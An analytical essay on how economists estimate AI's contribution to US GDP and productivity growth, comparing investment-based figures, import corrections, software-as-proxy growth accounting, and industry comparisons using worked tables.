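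The Federal Reserve note by Soto and colleagues counts software, computers and related equipment, data-centre buildings and power facilities. These categories added 1.18 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, but net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, leaving 0.73. GDP grew by 2.1 percent that quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, so the AI-related categories accounted for about 35 percent of growth. In the previous quarter, imports reduced the contribution from 0.75 points to 0.14.

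The size of the import correction is uncertain. BEA doesn't report how many imported computers go to businesses and how many go to households, whose purchases aren't investment. Soto and colleagues therefore scale the computer trade figures by the share of capital goods in all trade in capital and consumer goods. If capital goods made up 60 percent of that trade, they would subtract only 60 percent of the amount that computer imports took off growth. Households don't buy AI servers, so when servers drive the increase in imports, this method probably subtracts too little and makes the 0.73 too high.

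Analysts also disagree about which imports to subtract. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn subtracts imports of semiconductors as well as computers, and finds that these roughly cancelled out the contribution of computer and software investment in the third quarter of 2026. But some of those chips went into products other than AI servers, so his method may subtract too much.

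Imports can also hide American production. Nvidia designs AI chips in the United States, but Asian factories make them. Carpinelli and colleagues note that official statistics understate what AI companies add to US GDP if they don't fully record the income from such designs as an export.

These choices explain much of the disagreement about 2025. Carson Group's *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data* counts IT equipment and software without subtracting imports, and finds that they contributed 0.8 percentage points, or 36 percent of growth. The quarterly figures from Soto and colleagues average about 0.5 points once imports are subtracted. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution at 0.4 points in the official figures, or 0.6 if BEA had measured AI investment fully. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, called the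 contribution "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated AI's contribution to growth from companies' revenue instead of investment categories. Fortune (2025) reported the estimate as about 0.3 percentage points a year since 2022, of which official GDP captured only about 0.1.

The import correction makes AI harder to separate from other software because it falls almost entirely on hardware, the part of the total that is easiest to link to AI. In the Federal Reserve estimate for the first quarter of 2026, computers, data centres and power facilities added 0.20 percentage points after subtracting imports, and software added the remaining 0.53. Nearly three-quarters of the estimate therefore comes from a category that combines AI with all other software.

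| Estimate | Period | What it counts | All software? | Imports | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | Not subtracted | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D, data centres | Yes | Not subtracted | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | Subtracted | About 20% |
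| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Yes | Partly subtracted | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes | Subtracted | 36% |

Counting what technology industries produce, rather than what businesses buy, avoids the import problem but also counts ordinary software. Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design contributed about 40 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. More than half of the second-quarter contribution came from systems design, an industry that also builds and installs ordinary software for clients.

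### Subtracting a trend

The categories in the Federal Reserve note were already adding to growth before the AI boom. Measured the same way, they contributed 0.41 percentage points in the first quarter of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The usual correction is to subtract the pre-boom trend.

In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared spending on computers and related equipment with its 2015–2022 trend and treated the excess as equipment for data centres. Trends that ended in 2021 or 2023 looked similar. In *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, Klein (2025) compared spending on data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment with its 2011–2022 trend. He estimated that the excess had made GDP 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger by the second quarter of 2025.

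Both estimates leave out software. Brandsaas and colleagues explain that recent changes in total software investment probably reflect AI developments beyond the software that runs data centres. Leaving software out is sensible in a study of data centres, but it means that neither estimate shows whether the method works for software, the largest item in the Federal Reserve's net figure.

An analyst could use the quarterly data from Soto and colleagues to estimate AI's contribution to GDP growth. One simple approach is to treat a category's average contribution in an earlier period as normal and attribute anything above that to AI. The earlier period could be 2022, the last year before generative AI spread, or 2023–24, the two years just before the surge in investment.

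| Percentage points of GDP growth | Software | Computers and related equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, first quarter of 2026 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Average in 2022 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Average in 2023–24 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| **Excess over 2022** | **0.21** | **0.61** |
| **Excess over 2023–24** | **0.41** | **0.54** |

Both baselines are reasonable. Generative AI had almost no effect on spending in 2022, but software investment grew unusually fast that year. The years 2023–24 are closer to the boom, but businesses were already buying generative AI, so this baseline subtracts some AI spending along with ordinary software spending. The excess for software is almost twice as large with the 2023–24 baseline as with the 2022 one. If the Federal Reserve estimate counted only this excess for software, AI's share of growth that quarter would fall from 35 percent to 20 percent with the 2022 baseline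 and 29 percent with the 2023–24 baseline.

The results for 2025 as a whole differ even more. Software contributed about 0.3 percentage points, roughly the same as in 2022, so the 2022 baseline attributes none of this to AI, while the 2023–24 baseline attributes about 60 percent. According to Carson Group, software investment grew by 14 percent in 2025, compared with 9 percent a year from 2010 to 2024. If the earlier rate is the baseline, about a third of that year's growth in software investment came from AI. The data aren't enough to determine which estimate is right, because nobody knows how much businesses would have spent on ordinary software without AI.

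### Why hardware is easier to assign

The baseline matters much less for computers because spending on them was fairly flat before the boom. Businesses invested in computers and related equipment at an annual rate of $144 billion in early 2021 and $155 billion at the end of 2022. By the first quarter of 2026 the rate had reached $384 billion. That increase stands out from almost any reasonable trend, although this method would also count a jump in ordinary laptop purchases as AI.

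AI hardware is also physically different. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, ordinary cloud services run mainly on general-purpose processors, while AI needs large groups of specialised chips, more power and stronger cooling. Someone inspecting a data centre could therefore often tell the two apart, but a licence for an office suite with a built-in assistant has no physical features that separate the AI from the other software.

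Still, data centres also host websites, databases and business programs that contain no AI. The large cloud companies don't publish separate revenue figures for AI and ordinary services, and Carpinelli and colleagues think ordinary services probably still bring in most of the companies' cloud revenue. Microsoft, for example, planned to spend about $80 billion in its 2025 financial year. Carpinelli and colleagues describe nearly all of it as investment in AI and data centres, but Microsoft said the centres would run "cloud-based applications" as well as AI.

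Companies' total capital spending is a worse guide to AI investment than the national accounts. Amazon spends the most of the large technology companies, but it spends much of that on warehouses and delivery. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

### Use and alternatives

Investment figures measure what businesses spend on AI rather than what they gain from using it, and the two can diverge widely. Carollo and colleagues find a sharp rise in data-centre investment but only small effects of AI on overall productivity so far.

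The figures also don't show what else the money, workers and materials would have produced. For that reason, Furman thought that without the boom, growth elsewhere might have made up about half of its contribution. Some later evidence fits his view. Knightley notes that business investment outside computers and software was lower than a year earlier in six consecutive quarters, from late 2024 to early 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI is drawing construction workers and chips away from other projects, and reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But there were also reasons unrelated to AI for other investment to fall. Baker mentions the deportation of construction workers, and Knightley mentions the end of a wave of subsidised chip-factory building.

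Spending on AI can also replace spending on other software. Suppose a company cancels a $1 million upgrade to its payroll system and buys a $1 million AI licence instead. Total software investment doesn't change, so neither method detects the AI purchase. Counting all software as AI shows no contribution to growth, and subtracting a trend shows no excess.

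## Growth accounting with software standing in for AI

Growth accounting measures what software adds to production once businesses own it, rather than what they spend on it. Economists used the method around 2000 to measure how much computers had added to growth. Bontadini and colleagues have applied it to AI, but they use figures for all software because figures for AI are missing. They find that software accounted for half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, and take this as a sign that AI is already raising productivity.

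### How economists measured what computers added

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), economists took about 13 years to agree on what information technology had contributed.

Part of the delay came from the small size of the computer stock, since even a fast-growing asset adds little to output growth if it earns a small share of income. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) calculates that the computer hardware stock grew by about 17 percent a year in the early 1990s. Hardware earned only 1.4 percent of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth.

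The statistics also had to improve. BEA had introduced a quality-adjusted price index for computers in 1985, so a failure to account for faster machines doesn't explain Solow's puzzle. But BEA didn't count software as investment until 1999. Oliner and Sichel had previously included only pre-packaged programs, and the new data let them add software that businesses commissioned or wrote for themselves. BLS extended quality-adjusted prices to more types of equipment in the late 1990s and began to measure the services that information technology provides as capital. Computers were also improving faster. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that computer prices fell by nearly 28 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, and that business investment in computers surged in response.

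Oliner and Sichel could then estimate separate contributions for hardware, software and communications equipment. Businesses don't report how much income each asset earns, so the researchers inferred it from what owning the asset costs:

**asset's income share = (net return + depreciation rate + rate of price decline) × value of the stock ÷ total income**

They assumed that all types of capital earn the same net return, because a business could otherwise raise its profits by moving money from one type to another. For personal computers in 1997, the net return was about 4 percent, depreciation about 30 percent and the price decline 34 percent, so a computer had to earn 68 cents a year for every dollar it was worth. Multiplying an asset's income share by the growth in its stock per hour worked gives the *use effect*, the growth that comes from businesses having more of the technology.

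The *production effect* is the growth that comes from higher TFP in the industries that make the technology. Oliner and Sichel inferred it from prices. If chip prices fall sharply while the prices of chipmakers' inputs hold steady, chipmakers must be getting much more efficient, or they would go out of business. Weak demand could also push chip prices down, but it would probably have squeezed profits, and Intel's average profit margin rose from 20 percent in the early 1990s to 25 percent in 1996–99.

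| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of hardware | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Use of software | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Use of communications equipment | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Production of computers and the chips in them | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| **US labour productivity growth** | **1.43** | **1.61** | **2.66** |

These figures come from the February 2000 draft, and the published ones differ slightly. Productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the early and late 1990s. Greater use of information technology accounts for 0.46 points of the rise, and more efficient production of computers and their chips for 0.26, together about two-thirds. Counting all chips, including those used in other products, raises the production effect to 0.37 points, the figure the San Francisco Fed (2001) reports from the published article. Information technology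 then accounts for nearly four-fifths of the rise.

Other economists got different estimates of how much computers added to growth. Jorgenson and Stiroh estimated that hardware added 0.46 percentage points a year to output growth in the late 1990s, and that software and communications equipment added another 0.30. Oliner and Sichel's figure for hardware was about 0.6. They compared their work with an earlier version of Jorgenson and Stiroh's, and traced the gap mainly to two differences. Jorgenson and Stiroh defined output more broadly, which made business computers a smaller part of the economy, and they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Across the studies Oliner and Sichel reviewed, estimates for hardware in the most recent period ranged from −0.27 to 0.82 points. The negative figure came from a model in which installing computers disrupts a firm's other work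 enough to outweigh the benefit.

Economists reached this range for an asset that had its own investment series and price index and an identifiable industry that made it, none of which AI has in the official accounts.

### Production and use of software

Bontadini and colleagues divide the economy into two sectors. The upstream sector makes knowledge that businesses use for years, such as software, research findings, designs and brands. The downstream sector uses this knowledge, along with machines, buildings and labour, to make everything else. A single company can operate in both sectors. For example, a carmaker's software laboratory is upstream and its assembly line is downstream.

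The upstream sector also uses its own products, since programmers use software to write software and AI developers use models to help build models. For this reason the researchers call AI an "innovation in the method of innovation" as well as a general-purpose technology. Hybrid corn is an older example, because it gave breeders a general method for creating varieties suited to particular places. Steam power spread much more widely but didn't provide a new way of inventing things.

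To measure what software has added so far, the researchers use the same two effects as the studies of computers:

**production effect = software industries' share of value added × their TFP growth**

**use effect = software's share of income × growth in software per hour worked**

The "software industries" are three groups in the official classification. The first is publishing, which includes newspapers and magazines as well as software. The second covers data processing, cloud computing and internet publishing. The third is computer systems design, which includes custom programming. These groups contain some businesses that make no software, but they leave out most of the software that other companies write for themselves. The researchers expect the two errors to roughly offset each other.

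The use effect covers both finished software and software R&D, the research behind new programs. US productivity statistics don't separate software R&D from other R&D, so the researchers estimated it from a government survey in which companies report the technologies their R&D concerns. In 2022, software R&D came to $303 billion, or 45 percent of the R&D that US businesses funded. The total includes software research within other projects, such as developing vehicle guidance systems, but the survey's definition excludes routine work, such as debugging or adding functions to an existing program.

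For 2017–24, the calculation for the US nonfarm business sector is:

| | Share | Annual growth | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production effect | 6.3% of value added | 5.6% (TFP) | 0.37 |
| Use effect | 6.9% of income | Nearly 10% (software per hour) | 0.67 |
| **Total** | | | **1.04** |

Multiplying 6.3 percent by 5.6 percent gives 0.35 rather than 0.37, probably because the researchers averaged yearly results. (Their October 2025 draft gives the industries' share as "0.063 percent" and dates the 0.37 to 2012–17 in its text. Both are slips, since the total for 2012–17 was only 0.4 and the industries' TFP growth was then 2.5 percent.)

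Labour productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year in 2017–24, so software contributed about half of the growth. In 2012–17 software contributed 0.4 of the 0.8 percentage points of annual growth. Software therefore also accounts for half of the acceleration between the two periods, or 0.6 of 1.2 points.

Much of this growth took place within the software industries. About a third of the use effect comes from their own growing stock of software and software R&D. Together with the production effect, that third accounts for roughly 0.6 of the 1.04 points, although these industries make up only about 6 percent of the business economy. Software use by all other businesses added only about 0.45 points. In their 2026 follow-up, Bontadini and colleagues also find that much of the recent rise in digital capital's share of income happened inside the software industries. Rented cloud software explains part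 of this pattern, but the official figures show little sign so far of a broad rise in that share across the economy.

### The official breakdown

BEA and BLS publish a joint account of the sources of US growth by industry and type of capital. It covers the whole economy, including government, and explains growth in output rather than output per hour. BEA (2026) reports these contributions:

| Percentage points a year | 1997–2024 | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
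|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| R&D | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Computers and communications equipment | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| All other capital | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Labour | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| **Output growth** | **2.33** | **2.28** | **2.68** |

Software accounts for about 9 percent of growth over the full period and 11 percent in 2021–24, far less than the half that Bontadini and colleagues report. Most of the difference comes from what each calculation includes. Finished software makes up about half of their use effect, or roughly 0.33 percentage points a year, which is close to the official figure of 0.29 for 2021–24. They add about the same amount for software R&D, plus the TFP growth of the software industries, and compare the total with growth in output per hour, which is lower than growth in output.

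The R&D figures don't match as well. In the official account, all R&D, including drug development, contributes 0.24 points in 2021–24 and 0.12 in the years before. Bontadini and colleagues estimate about 0.33 points in 2017–24 for software R&D alone. Their figure covers nonfarm business, which is about three-quarters of the economy, so the same R&D makes a larger contribution there. Adjusting for this closes most of the gap, but it would leave almost no contribution from other R&D. Their software R&D figure also depends on their own survey-based estimates, so it is the least certain part of the 1.04 points.

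The official account can also be used to roughly check the production effect. Over 1997–2024, the three groups of software industries contributed about 0.15 of the 0.65 percentage points of TFP growth. Makers of computers and electronics contributed 0.17, although they account for only about 1.5 percent of the economy. A large contribution from a small technology industry is therefore not new, and most of this one came before generative AI.

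BEA does not claim that AI caused any of this growth. The account also stops in 2024, before most of the recent surge in spending on AI computers.

### From software to AI

Bontadini and colleagues have good reasons to look for AI in the software figures. Businesses mostly get AI as software, so the use effect rises when AI leads them to acquire more software per hour. The figures also include model training, as part of software R&D. The researchers also point out that 2017, the year that separates the slower period from the faster one, is when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

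These arguments show that the software figures include AI, but not how much of them is AI. The researchers acknowledge this, writing that "further research would be necessary" to determine whether the acceleration reflects advances in AI. Their conclusion about AI holds only if one takes software "as a reflection of the impact of AI technologies". Summaries of the work are less careful. In the abstract of the published version, the researchers report that AI is already materially affecting official productivity measures. In the slides *AI as Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Corrado, Bontadini and colleagues (2025) put AI's contribution since 2017 at 1 percentage point a year, but that is the contribution of all software.

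That figure counts every payroll program, database and spreadsheet as AI. The same substitution would attribute to AI the 0.26 points that Oliner and Sichel found for software in 1996–99, when very few business programs used machine learning. Software's share of income had also been rising for decades. Oliner and Sichel put it at 0.9 percent in 1974–90 and 2.4 percent in 1996–99, and on a comparable definition it reached 6.9 percent in 2017–24.

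The timing also fits generative AI poorly. ChatGPT appeared about five years into the period, so only two of the seven years of growth, 2023 and 2024, came after it. To cause the whole 0.6-point rise in software's average contribution in those two years, generative AI would have had to add 0.6 × 7 ÷ 2 = 2.1 points in each. That is more than labour productivity grew in total in an average year of the period. Predictive AI could explain some of the earlier increase, but so could the move to cloud software and the spread of remote work during the pandemic.

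In *AI is everywhere but in the productivity statistics…*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he wasn't sure what the researchers, or anyone else, meant by AI. His doubt is justified here, because the researchers use three groups of technologies that are very different in size. They define modern AI as software that learns from data, then measure all software, and later attribute part of the result to generative AI to estimate future growth. Each step is understandable given the available data.

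### What simple assumptions imply

Several simple assumptions could turn software's contribution of about 1.0 point into a figure for AI:

| Assumption | AI's contribution in 2017–24 (points a year) | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| All software counts as AI | 1.0 | 50% |
| Only the rise since 2012–17 is AI | 0.6 | 30% |
| AI's share matches its share of 2025 software revenue, with predictive AI (about 30%) | 0.3 | 15% |
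| The same, without most predictive AI (17%) | 0.17 | 9% |
| AI's share matches its share of software R&D in 2022 (about one-eighth) | 0.13 | 6% |

The 1.0 figure overstates what AI added through software, because it also counts the contribution of ordinary programs. AI's total contribution could still be higher, because the figure leaves out AI chips and servers, any TFP gains among businesses that use AI, and most of the use effect of AI that businesses rent through the cloud.

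Counting only the rise assumes that ordinary software would have kept contributing 0.4 points. But software's income share grew from 4.9 to 6.9 percent between the two periods. That larger share would have raised the use effect by about 40 percent even if software per hour had grown no faster than before, and ordinary software may well explain much of that increase. The assumption also leaves out the contribution of predictive AI that companies were already using in 2012–17.

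Splitting the total by AI's share of revenue can put AI's contribution too high or too low. The revenue shares are worldwide figures for 2025, and AI's share was almost certainly smaller in most of 2017–24, which makes the estimate too high. But the split ignores how fast each type of software grows, which also affects its contribution to growth, and this can make the estimate too low. Suppose AI earns 10 percent of software's income, and the amount of AI per hour worked grows by 40 percent a year while the amount of ordinary software per hour worked grows by 6.7 percent. Software as a whole then grows by 10 percent per hour worked, and AI accounts for 40 percent of the use effect rather than 10 percent.

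A split by spending also treats a dollar of AI like a dollar of any other software. Under Oliner and Sichel's formula, an asset that loses value faster has to earn more while it lasts. With a net return of 4 percent and depreciation of 30 percent, ordinary software whose price falls by 5 percent a year must earn 39 cents per dollar of stock. If the price of AI falls by 30 percent a year, AI must earn 64 cents. A correct calculation would therefore need separate price indexes, as well as separate spending figures, for AI and ordinary software.

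The R&D share is closer to the data that Bontadini and colleagues used, since it comes from the same US survey. Companies reported spending $33 billion of their own money on AI research in 2022, and about eight times as much on software research. But they could list the same project under both headings, so the overlap is unknown. Bontadini and colleagues added half of the AI amount to their software total to allow for this. A share of research spending is also a poor guide to finished products, or to how efficiently the software industries work.

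Evidence from AI's users doesn't help much in choosing between these assumptions either. Corrado and colleagues report that finance, retail and manufacturing were among the six sectors that led in adopting AI software, yet all three reduced overall US TFP growth between 2018 and 2023. A large AI effect on TFP in those sectors therefore seems unlikely, but AI may have raised their TFP slightly while other problems lowered it by more. Any gains from owning more AI software would count as capital deepening rather than TFP.

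### Estimates of future growth

Bontadini and colleagues also estimate that AI could eventually add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The US figure happens to match software's past contribution, but it measures the *extra* growth from faster progress in making knowledge assets of all kinds.

The estimate follows from a model in which faster TFP growth upstream makes knowledge assets cheaper, so the rest of the economy acquires more of them:

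**extra growth = (upstream share × TFP advantage) + (upstream share × TFP advantage ÷ labour's income share)**

The first term is the production effect and the second is the use effect. The TFP advantage is how much faster TFP grows upstream than elsewhere. For the United States, the assumed values are an upstream share of 15 percent, a TFP advantage of 2.5 points and a labour share of 60 percent. The production effect is 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 points and the use effect is 0.375 ÷ 0.6 = 0.625 points, for a total of 1.0 point. For Europe, the assumed values are an upstream share of 10 percent and an advantage of 1 point, which give a total of 0.27 points.

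The upstream shares start from investment in all knowledge assets, including marketing and design. In 2019 this was about 18 percent of value added in the US market sector and 14 percent in Europe. The researchers lowered both figures because AI may make these assets cheaper without an equal increase in demand. They based the US advantage on TFP growth in the software industries, which exceeded growth in the nonfarm business sector by 2.1 points in 2012–17 and 4.7 points in 2017–24. They attributed the 2.6-point increase to generative AI and rounded it to 2.5.

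The 1-point estimate therefore depends on the same step from software to AI as the historical one, and adds the assumption that AI will speed up marketing, design and other research as much as it has supposedly sped up software. Their own calculations show how much these choices matter:

| Upstream share of the economy | Extra growth with a 1-point advantage | Extra growth with a 2.5-point advantage |
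|---|---|---|
| 5% (roughly software alone) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

If AI caused only half of the rise in the software industries' advantage, the US estimate would fall to about 0.5 points. The estimate would fall to about 0.33 points if AI had the full effect on software but none on other knowledge assets.

Europe's lower estimate reflects a gap that existed before generative AI. In 2015–19 software added 0.47 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, 0.28 in the United Kingdom and 0.20 in a group of ten EU countries. The European figures include software R&D and the US figure doesn't, so the true gap was probably wider. TFP in the EU's software industries barely grew, and businesses there added software more slowly. The researchers assume that this weakness will carry over to AI.

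The estimate also leaves out several things that could change it. It would be higher if AI sped up basic science or if companies learned from one another's AI systems. Gains could also fade once AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to learn. The model describes growth after the economy has fully adjusted to AI, but doesn't estimate how many years that would take.

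## Comparing periods and industries

Growth accounting needs figures for AI, such as spending, that official statistics don't contain. Economists can avoid that problem by comparing productivity growth before and after AI spread, or between industries that use more and less of it. Both comparisons require an assumption about how productivity would have changed without AI.

### The US record since 2010

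Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, describes a pickup in US labour productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. Productivity jumped early in the pandemic and then fell back before the faster growth began in mid-2022. The new rate is still well below the nearly 3 percent a year of the 1995–2004 boom, but if it lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up about 7 percent higher than at the old rate.

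Syverson thinks the pandemic swing in productivity was mostly a measurement artifact. Suppose half of all hours worked produce $100 of output each and the other half, in restaurants and shops, produce $40. The average is $70 an hour. If lockdowns eliminate half of the restaurant and shop hours, the average rises to $80, although nobody has become more productive. It falls again when those workers return.

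Official statisticians measure the current period from the end of 2019, before the swing began. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts productivity growth at 2.3 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so the pickup has returned it to about its normal rate.

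Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the latest quarter, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. BLS had first reported 3.6 percent for the quarter, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had put growth over the year at 2.1 percent. The 0.3-point revision to the yearly figure is almost half the 0.7-point pickup that economists are trying to explain, so a single year's growth is weak evidence about AI.

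The size of the pickup also depends on the dates and data. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) use a different set of industry data in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin. They find that growth rose from 1.2 percent a year in 2010–19 to about 2.5 percent between mid-2022 and mid-2025. This pickup of 1.3 points is nearly twice Syverson's.

### Did growth pick up too early?

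Productivity growth rose before many businesses had generative AI. In November 2026, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve concluded that the pickup "likely reflects factors that predated the diffusion" of generative AI. The official figures support that timing. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, and Syverson's figure for the period since mid-2022 is 2.2 percent, so growth must also have averaged at least 2 percent between those two dates, before ChatGPT existed.

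Syverson agrees that the timing counts against AI as the only initial cause, because AI investment was still very small relative to the economy when the acceleration began. He points to another possible cause that fits the timing better. Unusually many people changed jobs and started businesses as the economy emerged from the pandemic. Both can raise productivity if workers move to employers that make better use of them.

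In *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, Çakır Melek and Gallin describe a 2024 debate between economists who attributed productivity growth to the business cycle and those who saw the start of a lasting improvement. AI may also raise productivity through investment rather than use. According to *Higher U.S. Productivity Growth*, in the newsletter incprodmonitor, investment in data centres requires relatively little labour. A building boom can therefore raise output per hour across the economy even if office workers produce no more than before.

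The date when growth picked up is weak evidence of what is sustaining it now. Suppose job changes and new businesses added 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth in 2023, when AI added nothing. By 2026 their contribution has fallen to 0.3 points and AI's has risen to 0.4. Productivity grows by 2.2 percent in both years, so the growth rate alone doesn't show that its causes have changed. Syverson makes a similar point without the numbers, and adds that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

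Jason Furman said in July 2026 that AI had perhaps added a cumulative 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019 (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He presented this as a judgement and didn't describe a calculation behind it. If all of that gain came after the end of 2022, AI added about 0.14 points a year, or a fifth of Syverson's 0.7-point pickup.

Economists disagree about whether TFP growth has picked up. Syverson says it follows the same pattern as labour productivity. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that TFP explained none of the labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, but BLS credits TFP with 0.8 points of growth in 2025. Part of the disagreement may come from how intensively businesses were using their existing staff and equipment, which affects output without any change in technology. CIO Dive reports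 an estimate that, with this effect removed, TFP grew only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026. Even if that estimate is right, AI software that businesses own could still have contributed to growth, because growth accounting counts it as capital rather than as part of TFP.

It may take years to establish when any AI boom began. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers at the San Francisco Fed who think one may have begun but will "only become clear in retrospect", as in the 1990s. Productivity growth in US business rose by about 1.4 percentage points after 1995, twice the recent pickup that Syverson reports. Yet when Kevin Stiroh, then at the New York Fed, reviewed statistical tests for a change around 1995, he judged that "the evidence is not overwhelming".

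### How large AI's gains would need to be

A simple calculation tests whether AI could have caused the whole pickup:

**gain needed at businesses that use AI = extra productivity growth ÷ their share of the economy**

In Census surveys, about 5 percent of US firms reported using AI around 2022. If those firms produced 5 percent of output, their productivity growth would have had to rise by 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 percentage points each year to add 0.7 points to the whole economy's annual growth. That is implausible for a technology that many of them were only testing.

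However, the share of firms using AI understates the share of the economy using it, because large firms adopt AI earlier. According to Federal Reserve figures in TechInformed, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but have 56.2 percent of employment. If half of these large firms used AI in 2022 and all the other users had fewer than 50 employees, the 5 percent of firms using AI would have had about 29 percent of employment, and the gain needed would fall to 2.4 percent a year.

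More recent adoption figures differ even more. TechInformed gives one estimate of 18 percent of firms and another, weighted by employment, of 78 percent.

| Share of the economy using AI | Extra growth needed at users, per year |
|---|---|
| 5% (share of firms around 2022) | 14% |
| 18% (recent share of firms) | 3.9% |
| 29% (invented example for 2022, by employment) | 2.4% |
| 78% (recent share, by employment) | 0.9% |

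The last row counts every employee of a firm that uses AI anywhere, which makes AI look like an easier explanation than it is. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If AI helps with only a tenth of the work at the firms in the last row, that work would have to become 9 percent more productive every year for AI to be the explanation.

The table also assumes that users' productivity keeps rising at the same rate. If each business instead gets a single gain when it adopts AI, growth depends on how quickly businesses adopt it. If businesses with 10 percent of employment adopt AI each year, each must become 7 percent more productive to add 0.7 percentage points to growth.

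Based on this calculation, generative AI is unlikely to have caused the initial pickup, but it could still be a cause of growth in 2026. The calculation is even less informative about predictive AI, which was already part of the 1.5 percent baseline and has no launch date for comparing growth before and after. If its contribution grew around 2020, predictive AI could have helped cause the initial pickup. So could ordinary software, which businesses bought in large amounts during the pandemic to let people work and shop from home.

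### Comparing industries

Comparisons between industries can remove some causes that affect the whole economy, such as a recession or a change in interest rates. The standard method is *difference-in-differences*. An economist measures how much growth changed in industries that use a lot of AI, then subtracts the change in industries that use less:

**estimated effect = change in the AI-intensive group − change in the comparison group**

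The subtraction isolates AI's effect only if the two groups' growth rates would have changed by the same amount without AI. The rates don't need to be equal at the start.

Highfill and Samuels at BEA applied this method to 61 private industries in February 2026. They ranked 19 broad sectors by the share of firms that reported using AI in the Census Bureau's survey covering 2020–22, and treated the top quarter as AI-intensive. That gave them five sectors: information; real estate and rental; professional and technical services; company management; and education. Between them these sectors contain 11 of the 61 industries. The researchers then estimated:

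**growth in an industry in a given year = industry effect + year effect + β × (1 if AI-intensive and after 2021, otherwise 0) + error**

The industry effect accounts for each industry's usual growth rate. The year effect accounts for anything that changes growth equally in every industry that year. β is the remaining extra growth in AI-intensive industries in 2022 and 2023.

The estimate for TFP was 2.1 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.6 and a range of roughly 1 to 3.3 points. The estimate for labour productivity was 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.7, which is not significantly different from zero at the usual 95 percent level. Highfill and Samuels describe the work as preliminary. They gave every industry equal weight whatever its size, so the 2.1 points does not measure AI's contribution to national growth.

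The result also depends heavily on which year's survey defines the groups. When Highfill and Samuels used AI adoption in 2016–18 instead, the TFP estimate fell to 0.9 points and the labour productivity estimate to 0.55, and neither was statistically significant. The only change in the AI-intensive group was that finance and insurance replaced education. Finance was among the leading users of AI in the earlier survey, so a real effect of AI probably should not depend on excluding it.

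### A slowdown in the comparison group

Average growth rates from the BEA paper reproduce both of the main estimates, and show where they come from:

| Average growth, percent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| **Difference in TFP changes** | | | **2.15** |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
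| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| **Difference in labour productivity changes** | | | **1.30** |

About 40 percent of the TFP estimate comes from falling TFP in the comparison group. For labour productivity, the share is 94 percent. Output per hour in AI-intensive industries grew almost exactly as fast after 2021 as before, while growth elsewhere stopped.

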